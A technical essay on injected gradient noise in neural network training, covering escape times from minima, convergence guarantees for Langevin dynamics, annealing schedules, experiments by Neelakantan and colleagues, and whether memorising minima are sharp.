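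Zhang and colleagues tested the link between volume and generalisation on a network with 1,320 parameters. They trained it to tell aeroplanes from cars on 500 small images, few enough for the network to fit them all. They estimated volume from the logarithms of the curvatures, leaving out any curvatures they couldn't distinguish from zero. Over 50 runs of minibatch training, solutions with more volume tended to have lower test error.

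In a second experiment, they replaced the minibatch noise with Gaussian noise that matched its variance in each parameter but was drawn independently across parameters. These runs ended in minima with less volume on average than those found by minibatch training. The noisy phase lasted 80,000 steps, and the experiment doesn't show whether that was long enough to approach the long-run distribution. The discarded curvatures also belong to the flattest directions, which may contribute most of the volume.

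### How long a run takes to leave a minimum

To move from one minimum to another, a run usually has to climb. The easiest route crosses a saddle point, where the gradient is zero and the loss falls in one direction and its opposite but rises in all the others. The barrier height ΔL is the loss at the saddle minus the loss at the minimum. For weak noise, Kramers' law gives the average time to cross. In steps of noisy gradient descent with a small learning rate, it is

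(1/η) × (2π/|λ_b|) × √(|det H_b|/det H_a) × exp(βΔL)

where H_a is the Hessian at the minimum, H_b is the Hessian at the saddle, and λ_b is the saddle's one negative curvature. In one dimension this becomes

(1/η) × 2π/√(λ_a|λ_b|) × exp(βΔL)

The barrier height is in the exponent, while the curvatures affect only the factor in front of the exponential. With η = 0.01, β = 1,000 and a curvature of −1 at the saddle, the average numbers of steps are as follows.

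| Curvature at the minimum | Barrier of 0.01 | Barrier of 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (sharp) | 14 million | 300 billion |
| 0.01 (flat) | 140 million | 3 trillion |

Doubling the barrier multiplies the escape time by e^10, or about 22,000. Making the minimum 100 times flatter multiplies it by only 10, the same effect as raising the barrier by 0.0023. A run therefore escapes a flat minimum with a barrier of 0.01 about 2,200 times sooner than a sharp one with a barrier of 0.02. If memorising minima have higher barriers than the alternatives, their sharpness does little to help a run escape.

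These escape times are averages. According to Berglund, for weak noise the time to escape has an exponential distribution, so the chance of escaping in the next step doesn't depend on how long the run has already been in the minimum. A run of one million steps has a 7% chance of escaping the sharp minimum when the barrier is 0.01, and about a 1 in 300,000 chance when it is 0.02. Berglund also notes that the exponential factor has long been established, but the first full proof of the multidimensional formula dates from 2004.

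Kramers' law agrees with the Gibbs distribution. For two minima on either side of the same saddle, the ratio of their escape times is

√(det H₂/det H₁) × exp(β(L₂ − L₁))

because everything about the saddle cancels. This is also the ratio of their basin weights. A high barrier slows the crossing equally in both directions, so it doesn't change the long-run shares, only how long a run takes to reach them.

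In many dimensions, the factor in front of the exponential can become very large. Xie, Sato and Sugiyama (2020), in *A Diffusion Theory For Deep Learning Dynamics*, describe the preference for flat minima under injected noise as polynomial, because the escape time varies as a power of the curvature. If all d curvatures at the minimum fall by the same factor and the saddle stays the same, the escape time grows by that factor to the power d/2. Making a minimum 100 times flatter in ten directions therefore multiplies the escape time by 10^10, which at β = 1,000 has the same effect as raising the barrier by 0.023. For minibatch noise, by contrast, the curvature appears in the exponent in their theory.

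One experiment simulated escapes from minima of a standard test function and of a small neural network. To vary the sharpness, every parameter was multiplied by √k inside the loss, which multiplies every curvature by k without changing the barrier. The escape rate under injected noise rose in proportion to k, and its logarithm fell linearly with inverse temperature, as Kramers' law predicts. This rescaling changes the saddle as much as the minimum, so the ratio of the two determinants in the formula stays the same and only the factor |λ_b| changes. The experiment therefore supports the exponential effect of temperature but doesn't test the effect of a minimum's volume.

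A run also leaves a basin sooner when there are several routes out, because their escape rates add up. If a minimum has 1,000 equally easy saddles around it, a run stays there for a thousandth of the time it would with one. Xie and colleagues suggest that higher dimension may increase the number of such routes. At β = 1,000, a minimum would need about 22,000 times as many routes to offset a rise in the barrier from 0.01 to 0.02.

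### When there is no barrier

Flat directions are also a problem for Kramers' law, because a zero curvature makes the ratio of determinants zero, infinite or undefined. *Mean First Passage Times and Eyring-Kramers formula for Fluctuating Hydrodynamics* (Liu, Sprittles and Grafke, 2024) derives a corrected formula for physical systems with conserved quantities, where the same problem occurs. In many neural networks, doubling the weights going into a neuron and halving those coming out leaves the network's predictions unchanged, and each such symmetry also creates a flat direction.

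Separate minima may not be common in large networks either. Huang and Deng review experiments and proofs showing that paths of nearly constant low loss connect many of the minima that training finds. A run can diffuse along such a path without needing a rare sequence of noise draws to carry it over a barrier. With η = 0.01 and β = 1,000, it typically moves a distance of 1 along a flat path in 50,000 steps and a distance of 10 in 5 million. Moving a distance of 1 is nearly 300 times faster than crossing a barrier of 0.01 from the sharp minimum above.

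Xie and colleagues argue that movement along such flat paths is negligible, but their argument concerns minibatch noise, which almost vanishes in flat directions. Isotropic noise is equally strong in every direction. If a flat path leads from a memorising solution to one that generalises, isotropic noise can move the run along it, and the log det H term favours the wider stretches of the valley. How quickly a run leaves a memorising solution may therefore depend more on whether such a path exists than on curvature.

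### What theorems guarantee

Kramers' law applies to one escape at a time. Raginsky and colleagues bounded the number of steps for a whole run to approach the Gibbs distribution from its starting point. Apart from logarithmic factors, their bound is

β(d + β)/(gε⁴)

where ε sets the accuracy and g is the spectral gap, which measures how fast Langevin dynamics forgets where it started. The learning rate must be below (ε/log(1/ε))⁴. For ε = 0.1 that is about 0.0000036, far smaller than learning rates in common use.

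The main difficulty is g. With several minima, the distribution of a run stops depending on its starting point only after the run has crossed the barriers between them, so 1/g grows exponentially in β. Raginsky and colleagues point out that a better analysis can't remove this dependence. Their general estimate of 1/g also grows exponentially in the number of parameters d. For 1,000 parameters, e^d is about 10^434. But the dependence on d comes from a worst-case bound, which they call "very conservative", and it doesn't prove that a typical network needs so many steps.

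They suggest a β of order log N to limit the exponential in β. With 50,000 training examples, log N is about 11, whereas a model with a million curved directions needs a β of about 50 million to keep the loss added by the noise down to 0.01. Under their assumptions the excess loss still goes to zero as N grows, but only in proportion to 1/log N, and the number of steps remains exponential in d. They also describe making the bound on 1/g independent of dimension by running the algorithm on a smoothed version of the loss. That changes the function being minimised, so the resulting bound doesn't apply to ordinary noisy gradient descent.

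Later work improved other parts of the bound. *Global Convergence of Langevin Dynamics Based Algorithms for Nonconvex Optimization* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2017) reduced the number of steps from about d/(gε⁴) to d/(gε), treating β as a constant. At ε = 0.01, that is a million times fewer steps. Its spectral gap, defined for the discrete algorithm, is still of order e^(−d). In the bound of Raginsky and colleagues, the error from using finite steps grows with the length of the run. *Nonasymptotic estimates for Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics under local conditions* (Zhang, Akyildiz and colleagues, 2019) bounds this error by a constant times the square root of the learning rate, regardless of the length of the run. The number of steps still contains a factor that is exponential in d/β, as well as a separate constant for the speed at which the dynamics converges.

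These theorems may set a stricter standard than training needs, because a run can reach a good solution long before it has visited every region in the right proportion. *Mixing times of Langevin dynamics for spiked matrix models* (2026), for example, studies the recovery of a direction hidden in a random matrix by moving a point on a sphere. The best answers form two mirror-image regions, one in each half of the sphere. From any starting point, Langevin dynamics settles into a mixture of the two regions in a time proportional to the logarithm of the dimension, but crossing between the halves takes a time exponential in the dimension. The slow crossing doesn't matter here because the two halves are equally good. If one of them contained memorising solutions, where a run started could determine how well the model generalised.

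Better guarantees exist for very wide two-layer networks. Huang and Deng describe a theory that tracks the distribution of the neurons' weights instead of each weight. The loss can be convex in that distribution, with no separate local minima, even when it isn't convex in the weights. When it is convex in the distribution, training with injected noise converges exponentially fast to the minimum of the free energy, which is the loss plus a term that is lower when the neurons are more spread out. For a network with N neurons, the remaining error per neuron is of order 1/N. The speed of convergence depends on the temperature and on a constant that measures how easily the noise moves a single neuron around, so convergence is slow here too when the noise is very weak.

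### Why saddle points are easier

Noise moves gradient descent away from a saddle point far faster than out of a minimum. Near a saddle, the gradient pushes the parameters away along the direction of negative curvature, so the noise only has to start the movement. With η = 0.01, β = 1,000 and a curvature of −1, each step multiplies the displacement by 1.01 and adds fresh noise with a standard deviation of 0.0045. The typical displacement reaches 1 after about 350 steps.

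Lowering the temperature a hundredfold raises the time to leave the saddle to about 580 steps. For the sharp minimum with a barrier of 0.01, the same change raises the average escape time from 14 million steps to about 10^437. The gap is so large because the time to leave a saddle depends only logarithmically on the noise, while the time to leave a minimum depends on it exponentially.

Without noise, saddle points can seriously slow gradient descent. *Gradient Descent Can Take Exponential Time to Escape Saddle Points* (Du, Lee and colleagues, 2017) constructs losses on which plain gradient descent takes exponential time from ordinary random starting points, while a version with random perturbations takes polynomial time. *How to Escape Saddle Points Efficiently* (Jin, Ge and colleagues, 2017) proves that the perturbed version's running time depends very little on the number of parameters,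 d. It needs on the order of log⁴(d)/ε² steps to find a point where the gradient is at most ε and no curvature is strongly negative. For a million parameters, log⁴(d) is about 36,000. An earlier bound by Ge and colleagues, for noise added at every step, grew at least as fast as d⁴, which is 10^24 for a million parameters.

Jin and colleagues analyse an algorithm that runs plain gradient descent until the gradient is small, then moves the parameters once by a random amount drawn uniformly from a small ball, and waits a set number of steps before it may do so again. This differs from noisy gradient descent as defined here. In *On Nonconvex Optimization for Machine Learning*, Jin, Netrapalli and colleagues (2019) extend the result to perturbed minibatch training. The dependence on dimension stays logarithmic if the minibatch gradients change smoothly with the parameters, and otherwise becomes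 linear. They also note that finding the global minimum of a general nonconvex loss is NP-hard, so a comparably fast guarantee for reaching the best minimum is unlikely to exist for all losses.

Fast escape from saddles could explain why Neelakantan and colleagues saw lower training losses with gradient noise, but it doesn't help prevent memorisation. A memorising minimum has no negative curvature, so it already meets these theorems' condition for success. If a random perturbation there doesn't lower the loss by a set amount, the 2017 algorithm stops and returns that minimum.

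## Lowering the noise during training

Constant noise keeps the loss above its minimum by about 1/(2β) for each curved direction, however long training lasts. Weaker noise would reduce this excess but make escape from a minimum exponentially slower. Annealing avoids the choice of a single temperature by starting with strong noise, which lets the run move between regions, and then reducing it so that the run can descend to the bottom of the region it has reached.

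The optimisation method simulated annealing takes its name from metallurgy, where heating a metal and cooling it slowly makes its crystals grow larger. Kirkpatrick and colleagues (1983) and Cerny (1985) proposed the method independently, according to Tang and Zhou's *Simulated annealing from continuum to discretization* (2021).

Annealing removes only some of the noise's effects. Suppose training continues for 1,000 steps without noise, with η = 0.01. A displacement of 1 shrinks to 0.00004 in a direction with curvature 1, but only to 0.90 where the curvature is 0.01. With no curvature it stays at 1. The parameters therefore stay in the basin they reached under noise and keep their drift along flat directions, but lose their displacement in steep ones.

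Annealing can widen the generalisation gap because it keeps the drift. In the model with two parameters and one training example, another 1,000 steps without noise reduce the added training loss from 0.0025 to practically zero but leave the added loss on a new example at 0.25. Annealing can improve generalisation only if the strong early noise takes the run to a region with better solutions than it would otherwise have found.

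### Logarithmic cooling

Grenander, and Geman and Hwang in 1986, suggested lowering the temperature of Langevin dynamics as a way to process images with continuous grey levels, according to *Simulated Annealing Type Algorithms for Multivariate Optimization*. The schedule with a guarantee is

T(t) = E/log t

where T = 1/β is the temperature, E is a constant and t is training time, the number of steps multiplied by η. Chiang, Hwang and Sheu (1987) proved that if E is large enough and the loss is suitably behaved, the run converges in probability to the set of global minima. In other words, the chance that its loss exceeds the lowest possible value by more than any fixed tolerance goes to zero.

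How large E must be depends on the critical depth of the loss. Each local minimum that isn't global has a smallest climb that lets a run reach the global minimum, and the critical depth is the largest of these climbs. As the run gets longer, its probability of success tends to 1 if E is above the critical depth, but not if E is below it. Tang and Zhou attribute the proof of failure to Holley and colleagues (1989) and the proof of success to Miclo (1992). Hajek had already found the same threshold for problems with finitely many states, in *Cooling Schedules for Optimal Annealing*.

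The logarithm comes from the exponential in Kramers' law. Leaving out the factor in front, a run at temperature T crosses a barrier of height ΔL at a rate of exp(−ΔL/T). Under the schedule above, this becomes

exp(−ΔL log t/E) = t^(−ΔL/E)

Adding up this rate over all future times gives the expected number of crossings. The total is infinite if E is at least ΔL, so the run always gets another chance to leave. If E is smaller, the total is finite and the run may stay forever. If E is half of ΔL, the rate is 1/t² and the total from t = 100 onward is 0.01, so a run still in the minimum at that time has about a 1% chance of ever leaving it.

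Such cooling is extremely slow. With a critical depth of 0.01 and η = 0.01, the fastest schedule that meets the condition takes about this long to reach a given β:

| β | Steps |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.2 million |
| 2,000 | 49 billion |
| 10,000 | 10^45 |

A model with a million curved directions needs a β of about 50 million, and at that β the number of steps has more than 200,000 digits.

These figures assume a constant learning rate. *Metropolis-type Annealing Algorithms for Global Optimization in IRd* (Gelfand and Mitter, 1990) gives a version for discrete steps, with a learning rate of A/k at step k and noise of variance B/(k log log k) added after the gradient step. The temperature is then (B/A)/(2 log log k). The second logarithm appears because, with a learning rate of A/k, training time grows only as log k. Going from a million steps to a trillion lowers the temperature by about 21%.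 The proof allows random errors in the gradient, even ones of unbounded variance, so it can also cover minibatch training with added noise.

Tang and Zhou bound the probability that the loss is still more than δ above its minimum by a constant times t^(−r), where r can be as large as the smaller of δ/E and ½(1 − E*/E), and E* is the critical depth. For E* = 0.01 and δ = 0.001, the best choice is E = 0.012, which gives r = 1/12. Cutting the bound tenfold then takes 10^12 times as long. Their upper bound on the constant also grows exponentially with the number of parameters. They assume that the loss has no direction of zero curvature wherever its gradient vanishes, so their result does not cover large networks, which have flat directions.

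Adding momentum doesn't remove the need to lower the noise slowly. *Convergence of the kinetic annealing for general potentials* (2021) also proves that Langevin dynamics with inertia converges under slow logarithmic schedules and fails under faster ones.

### Why the global minimum may be the wrong target

A solution that fits the training set perfectly by memorising it can be a global minimum of the training loss, so a run that ends there satisfies the theorem.

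In the limit of zero temperature, flatness matters only when several minima share the lowest loss. Gelfand and Mitter prove that, under their conditions, the distribution of the annealed run approaches the limit of the Gibbs distribution as the temperature goes to zero. By the formula for basin weights, isolated global minima then have probabilities proportional to det(H)^(−1/2), which favours flatter ones. Any difference in loss, however small, eventually outweighs a difference in flatness.

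An example with ten parameters shows how much the speed of cooling matters. Suppose a sharp minimum has curvature 1 in every direction, and a flat one has curvature 0.01 in every direction and a loss 0.01 higher. The saddle between them lies 0.02 above the sharp minimum and 0.01 above the flat one, and has curvature of magnitude 1 in every direction. The flat minimum has about 500 million times the weight of the sharp one at β = 300, but the sharp one has about 1,000 times the weight of the flat one at β = 3,000.

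With η = 0.01, Kramers' law gives an average time of about 250,000 steps to leave the sharp minimum at β = 300. Returning from the flat minimum takes about 10^14 steps at β = 300 and about 10^26 at β = 3,000. A run of a few million steps that cools from β = 300 to β = 3,000 will therefore probably end in the flat minimum. Logarithmic cooling with a large enough constant would eventually return it to the sharp minimum, which is the global one. If flat minima generalise better, stopping early is better here than reaching the global minimum.

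### What faster cooling guarantees

Practical schedules lower the temperature much faster than 1/log t. If the temperature falls as T₀/tᵃ for some positive a, the escape rate exp(−ΔL tᵃ/T₀) sums to a finite value over time for every barrier height. The run therefore makes finitely many crossings and then stays in one basin, where it behaves more and more like plain gradient descent. For a well-behaved loss, this guarantees only a local minimum, which depends on where the run was when the crossings became too slow.

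A simpler alternative is to keep the temperature fixed for a while and then switch the noise off, a method that physicists call quenching. Kontoyiannis and Meyn (2026), in *Fast PAC Global Optimization via Restarted Langevin*, compare it with logarithmic cooling. They run one or more noisy searches, keep the point with the lowest loss that any of them visited, and follow the gradient down from there. For a failure probability p and a tolerance ε, their approximations for the total time are

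- exp(E log(1/p)/ε) for logarithmic cooling
- exp(E log(1/p)/m) for one noisy search, plus a descent time proportional to log(1/ε)

The constant E is slightly larger than the dominant barrier. The margin m is how far above the lowest loss a point can be and still be certain to lead downhill to the global minimum. Logarithmic cooling has to lower the temperature enough to meet the final tolerance ε, whereas the noisy search only has to get within m of the lowest loss. With E = 0.01, p = 1%, m = 0.005 and ε = 0.0005, the exponential is about 10^40 for logarithmic cooling and 10^4 for the noisy search.

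The approximations hold for low temperatures and leave out factors that can grow with the number of parameters. In experiments on standard test functions, Kontoyiannis and Meyn found that the theory gave useful guidance in some cases and unreliable numerical predictions in others. Their method also chooses the visited point with the lowest loss. When applied to training loss, this rule does not guard against choosing minima where the model has memorised its training data.

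### Annealing the learning rate

Welling and Teh also anneal, but they lower the learning rate and keep the temperature constant. Their learning rate follows

ηₜ = a(b + t)^(−γ), with γ above 0.5 and at most 1

where a and b are constants. Because γ is at most 1, the learning rates add up to infinity, so the run can travel as far as it needs to. Because γ is above 0.5, the sum of their squares is finite, which makes the effect of minibatch noise die out.

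When the loss is an average over N examples, the noise injected at each step has variance 2ηₜ/N, where ηₜ is the learning rate. Minibatch sampling adds variance ηₜ²v, where v is the variance of the minibatch noise in one coordinate of the gradient, and this term shrinks faster as the learning rate falls. For N = 50,000 and v = 0.01, the minibatch variance is 2.5 times the injected variance at ηₜ = 0.01, equal to it at ηₜ = 0.004, and one-fortieth of it at ηₜ = 0.0001.

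The run thus begins much like ordinary minibatch training and ends as a sampler from the Bayesian posterior. Welling and Teh watch for this change, which they call a sampling threshold, and start collecting samples once the run passes it. The method protects against overfitting by using many plausible models instead of one. The final parameters are one draw from the posterior, so the theory doesn't imply that they generalise better than a minimum would.

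Holding the temperature at 1/N requires increasing the noise scale σ as the learning rate η shrinks. At N = 50,000 and η = 0.01, σ is 0.063, so the random part of a step has a standard deviation ησ of 0.00063. Reducing η to 0.0001 raises σ to 0.63, but ησ still becomes ten times smaller.

If σ stays fixed instead, the temperature falls in proportion to η, so cutting η a hundredfold lowers the temperature as much as cutting σ tenfold. Cutting η also slows the descent a hundredfold, which cutting σ does not. Most training runs already decay the learning rate, which anneals the injected noise even when σ is constant and weakens minibatch noise too.

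### The schedule of Neelakantan and colleagues

Neelakantan and colleagues took the decay in their schedule from Welling and Teh but applied it to the noise in the gradient:

σₜ² = c/(1 + t)^0.55

Their paper writes η for the constant c, and the values they tried were 0.01, 0.3 and 1.0. At a constant learning rate, the temperature falls in proportion to σₜ². The differences between the schedules are large:

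| Schedule | Temperature proportional to | Fall in temperature from step 100 to step 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic, counted in steps | 1/log(1 + t) | 2 times |
| Gelfand and Mitter | 1/log log t | 1.5 times |
| Welling and Teh | constant | none |
| Fixed σ, learning rate falling as 1/√t | 1/√t | 10 times |
| Neelakantan and colleagues | 1/(1 + t)^0.55 | 12.5 times |

In a curved direction, the variance of the parameter follows the temperature towards zero. In a flat direction, the variances of all past draws add up:

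η²c[1 + 1/2^0.55 + 1/3^0.55 + … + 1/n^0.55] ≈ η²c × n^0.45/0.45

With a learning rate of 0.1, c = 0.01 and 10,000 steps, the sum in brackets is about 140 and the variance is 0.014, so an unconstrained weight drifts by about 0.12. Under constant noise at the initial level of σ = 0.1, it would drift by 1. The drift under the annealed schedule keeps growing, but more and more slowly, and would level off only with an exponent above 1.

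A drift of 0.12 matters because the first network in the paper starts with weights whose standard deviation is 0.1. By the end of such a run, the noise would have added as much randomness to an unconstrained weight as its random initialisation did.

### Trials on a very deep network

The network has 20 hidden layers of 50 units each and classifies handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. Its units are rectifiers, which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. Neelakantan and colleagues trained it by minibatch gradient descent without momentum, with c = 0.01. For each setting they did 20 runs at a learning rate of 0.1 and 20 at 0.01. The table gives the best run's test accuracy, followed by the average of the 40 runs in brackets.

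| Initial weights | Gradient clipping | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation 0.1 | none | 89.9% (43.1%) | 96.7% (52.7%) |
| Standard deviation 0.1 | at 100 | 90.0% (46.3%) | 96.7% (52.3%) |
| Standard deviation 0.1 | at 10 | 95.7% (51.6%) | 97.0% (53.6%) |
| Sussillo and Abbott's method | at 10 | 97.4% (92.1%) | 97.5% (92.2%) |
| He and colleagues' method | at 10 | 97.4% (91.7%) | 97.2% (91.7%) |
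| All zero | at 10 | 11.4% (10.1%) | 94.5% (49.7%) |

Noise helped a great deal when the initial weights were poor but made no real difference when they were good. It also gave no improvement in a five-layer network. In the best run, clipping the gradient at 10 achieved most of the gain without any noise.

The drift of the weights is a likely explanation, since the noise may have repaired the initialisation simply by making the weights larger. A layer of 50 rectifiers whose weights have a standard deviation of 0.1 halves the typical size of the signal. Over the 19 steps from the first hidden layer to the last, the signal shrinks about 500,000-fold, and the gradient shrinks similarly on its way back. Weights with a standard deviation of 0.2, the value that the method of He and colleagues gives for these layers, would preserve the signal. Adding a drift of 0.12 to the original weights raises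 their standard deviation to about 0.155, so the signal shrinks only about 130-fold.

At the lower learning rate of 0.01, the drift over 10,000 steps is 0.012, too small to have this effect. That fits the low averages, which Neelakantan and colleagues attribute to very slow convergence at this learning rate.

Starting with every weight at zero is an extreme case of the same difficulty. All the hidden units output zero and the gradient for every weight is zero, so gradient descent cannot change the weights. An accuracy of 11.4% is about what a network gets by always answering with the most common digit. Any small random change to the weights makes them differ and lets learning begin.

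Crossing barriers between minima is a less likely explanation. At a learning rate of 0.1 and c = 0.01, β starts at 2,000, doubles within three steps and passes 25,000 by step 100. For a one-dimensional barrier with curvatures of 1 and −1, Kramers' law gives at least one expected crossing over an endless run only if the barrier is lower than about 0.00007. The law is only a rough approximation for such low barriers, and extra dimensions can add escape routes, but the injected noise in these runs seems far too weak to move the parameters out of a minimum of any appreciable depth.

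### Trials on question answering and learned programs

Neelakantan and colleagues then tested noise on networks that were harder to initialise, starting with an End-To-End Memory Network. This network answers questions about a short text by learning which sentences to attend to. They added noise with c = 1.0 after clipping the gradient and trained for 200 epochs, or passes through the data. In one version they trained the full model from the start, and in the other they took its starting weights from a simplified model.

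| Training | Noise | Training error | Validation error | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One stage | no | 10.5% | 19.5% | 9.0 points |
| One stage | yes | 9.6% | 16.6% | 7.0 points |
| Two stages | no | 6.2% | 10.9% | 4.7 points |
| Two stages | yes | 5.9% | 10.8% | 4.9 points |

In one-stage training, validation error (the error on held-out examples) fell by 2.9 points, of which lower training error accounts for 0.9. The other 2 points reflect a narrower gap between training and validation error, which is the strongest sign of regularisation in the paper. With a better starting point, the gap didn't narrow. The paper describes the figures as typical and mentions fluctuations between runs, but doesn't report how large they were.

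Constant noise also worked on this network, though σ needed tuning and the best value was 0.001. The annealed σ starts at 1 and is still 0.042 after 100,000 steps. Since the temperature scales with σ², the annealed run is more than 1,000 times hotter than the constant one even then. If both amounts of noise help, it's hard to attribute the benefit to a particular temperature.

Neural Programmer answers questions about tables by choosing a sequence of arithmetic and logical operations. On questions about a single column of numbers, Neelakantan and colleagues tried 72 combinations of settings with three random initialisations each. One of the 216 runs without noise reached 100% test accuracy, compared with nine of the 216 with noise. If noise had no effect and the runs were independent, ten successes would split at least this unevenly about 2% of the time.

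They also compared noise with dropout, an established regulariser that switches off random units during training. No single-column run with dropout reached 100%. The results on two harder tasks, after careful selection of the settings, were mixed:

| Task | Neither | Noise | Dropout | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five columns of numbers | 95.3% | 98.7% | 97.4% | 99.2% |
| Numbers and text | 97.6% | 98.8% | 99.1% | 97.3% |

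Accuracy rose from 95.3% to 98.7%, the 72% reduction in error highlighted in the paper's abstract. On the second task, adding noise to a model with dropout lowered its accuracy by 1.8 points.

Neelakantan and colleagues tested gradient noise on the Neural Random-Access Machine (NRAM), a model that learns to use memory and pointers. Its task was to find the kth element of a linked list whose items sit at random places in memory. For each of the three best settings from a large search, they ran the same 100 random initialisations with noise (c = 0.3) and without. Noise raised the share of runs that reached 100% accuracy from 1% to 5%, from 0% to 22% and from 3% to 7%. The average rose from 1.3% to 11.3%.

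The largest trial used the Neural GPU, a network that learns algorithms through repeated convolutions. It trained on multiplying 20-digit binary numbers and faced 200-digit ones in the test. Out of 7,290 runs with each method, the following numbers succeeded:

| Test error below | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 28 | 58 |
| 2% | 90 | 159 |
| 3% | 172 | 282 |
| 5% | 387 | 570 |

More than 99% of the runs failed to reach an error below 1% even with noise. Noise changed how often a run happened to learn the algorithm.

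### Easier optimisation or less memorisation

Most of these gains seem to come from easier optimisation. A network that memorises has a low training error and a high test error, so noise that prevents memorisation should mainly lower the test error. Both errors fell in the Memory Network trials. Neelakantan and colleagues stress that added noise can lower the training loss, and they contrast it with minibatch noise, which they credit with reducing overfitting.

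On MNIST, a test accuracy near 43% or 11% is a sign that the network hasn't learned the task, since even an overfitted network would do far better. Adding dropout to the runs with poor initial weights lowered the best accuracy from 89.9% to 11.3%, so overfitting was evidently not their problem. The well-initialised networks are a better test of regularisation because they trained successfully. In those networks, noise changed the best accuracy by +0.1 and −0.2 points and the averages by no more than 0.1.

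The program-learning results are harder to classify. A Neural GPU that multiplied 20-digit numbers correctly but failed on 200-digit ones would have learned something specific to its training examples, and noise might steer training away from such solutions. Noise might equally help more runs learn multiplication at all. The counts cover only test error, so they are consistent with both explanations. An experiment would have to compare runs with and without noise at the same training error to distinguish them.

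Under Adam, decaying noise can also act as a gradual warm-up of the learning rate, which may account for some of the gains with Neural Programmer and the Neural GPU. The MNIST runs did not use Adam, so this explanation doesn't apply to them.

### Constant and decaying noise compared

Neelakantan and colleagues report that decaying noise worked better than constant noise in their experiments, but they give no table comparing the two. *How Shrinking Gradient Noise Helps the Performance of Neural Networks* (2021) examines why, using shallow, very wide networks. It describes a tension between training accuracy and generalisation that depends on the size of the noise and how fast it shrinks. This analysis helps explain why training with constant noise cannot match the test accuracy of training without noise, while suitably shrinking noise can match or exceed it.

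The analysis relies on a kernel, which measures how much a gradient step on one example changes the prediction for another. If the kernel stayed fixed, a network trained with squared error would behave like linear regression, where injected noise can never lower the expected test loss. In the paper, the kernel changes over time, so noise could still help. But very wide, shallow networks are an idealisation and differ greatly from the deep, narrow network in which noise made up for a poor start.

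A schedule matters less for weight noise, because the shifts do not stay in the parameters. *Simplicity Suffices for Parameter Noise Injection in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Leblanc, Lebel and colleagues, 2026) tested weight noise at a constant scale. In a small image classifier on CIFAR-100, a dataset with 100 classes, constant noise lowered the test error from 69.9% to 62.4%, averaged over five runs. Adapting the noise to the recent variance of the gradients did no better, at 62.6%. On two text-classification tasks, constant noise lowered the error by only 0.06 percentage points. An error above 60% is high for CIFAR-100, so the experiment doesn't show how such noise would affect a strong model.

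Researchers do anneal weight noise for another purpose. In graduated optimisation, the algorithm starts by minimising a smoothed loss, the average of L(θ + δ) over Gaussian shifts δ, and then makes the shifts smaller. If the loss contains a ripple cos(kθ), shifts with standard deviation s shrink it by a factor of exp(−k²s²/2). A ripple with k = 10 practically vanishes at s = 0.5 but has 61% of its original height at s = 0.1. Small local minima are therefore absent at first and reappear after the algorithm has found the broad shape of the loss. Sato and Iiduka's *Explicit and Implicit Graduated Optimization in Deep Neural Networks* evaluates this method with a theoretically optimal noise schedule on benchmark functions and modern networks, and discusses its limitations.

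### Current use

The 2015 schedule is still easy to use because both Optax and the older deep-learning library Chainer have built-in versions. Chainer's recommended settings are the original three values of c. Its function is called `exponential_decay_noise`, although the formula is a power law. Exponential decay that halved the variance every 1,000 steps would make it about 1,000 times smaller after 10,000 steps, whereas the power law reduces it about 160-fold by then, mostly in the first few hundred steps.

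Recent applications of decaying gradient noise are specialised. *Long-Term and Short-Term Transistor Aging in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) uses it to prepare networks for chips whose transistors slow with age. At a supply voltage of 0.6 V, the noise-trained network was up to 25% more accurate than the ordinary network on hardware with 20% ageing. At 0.8 V, it performed reasonably well when ageing exceeded 30%, but was less accurate than the ordinary network below that level. The noise imitates hardware errors, so the benefit is fault tolerance and has little to do with memorisation.

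Private training requires noise, so the purpose of a schedule there is to limit the damage the noise does. *On Dynamic Noise Influence in Differentially Private Learning* (2021) cites evidence that decreasing the noise during training gives a better final loss. In directions where the loss is curved, the effect of early noise soon fades, but noise added near the end has no time to fade, so it makes sense to add less then.

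Published recipes for training large language models generally don't include injected gradient noise. They do decay the learning rate, which gradually reduces the effect of minibatch noise, so a developer who wants annealed noise already gets some from this schedule.

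## Whether memorising minima are sharp

Those who expect noise to move a training run away from memorising minima usually reason that such minima are sharp. Checking whether they are sharp requires a definition of memorisation that doesn't depend on the shape of the loss.

### A score for memorisation

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, defined a score for each training example:

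score = P(the model predicts the example's label after training with it) − P(the model predicts that label after training without it)

The probabilities cover everything random in training, such as the starting weights and any injected noise. Feldman treats a label as memorised when its score exceeds a fixed threshold, for instance 0.5.

Suppose someone trains 100 networks on a full set of photographs, and another 100 for each photograph below with that photograph left out.

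| Photograph and its label | Networks giving the label, photograph included | Networks giving the label, photograph left out | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical dog, "dog" | 99 | 97 | 0.02 |
| Dog on a carpet, wrongly labelled "cat" | 98 | 3 | 0.95 |
| Dog of a rare hairless breed, "dog" | 96 | 30 | 0.66 |

The networks memorise the labels of both the mislabelled dog and the hairless one, although the hairless dog's label is correct.

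The average probability over the training set is the training accuracy when each example is included, and the accuracy on unseen examples when it is left out. The expected average score therefore equals the expected generalisation gap.

Overfitting, unlike memorisation, usually means fitting the training data so closely that test error rises. A network with 0% training error and 10% test error has an average score of 0.10, while one with 14% error on both has an average score of zero. The first network memorises more but has lower test error, so a regulariser that lowers the score doesn't necessarily lower test error.

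### Networks that fit random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) replaced every training label with a random one in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The networks in the table had no explicit regulariser such as weight decay.

| Network | Parameters | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
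|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1.65 million | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet | 1.39 million | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Three hidden layers of 512 units | 1.74 million | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
| One hidden layer of 512 units | 1.21 million | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

A network that hasn't seen an example predicts that example's random label about a tenth of the time, so the average memorisation score in these runs is about 0.9. Zhang and colleagues used the same learning-rate schedule for random labels as for true ones, and training took only slightly longer. On ImageNet, which has over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, a network fitted 95.20% of the random labels without explicit regularisers and about 90% with them.

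*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) argues that if training could find only simple functions, it would have left a high training error on the random labels. The same networks can therefore represent both the pattern in the true labels and an arbitrary list of answers.

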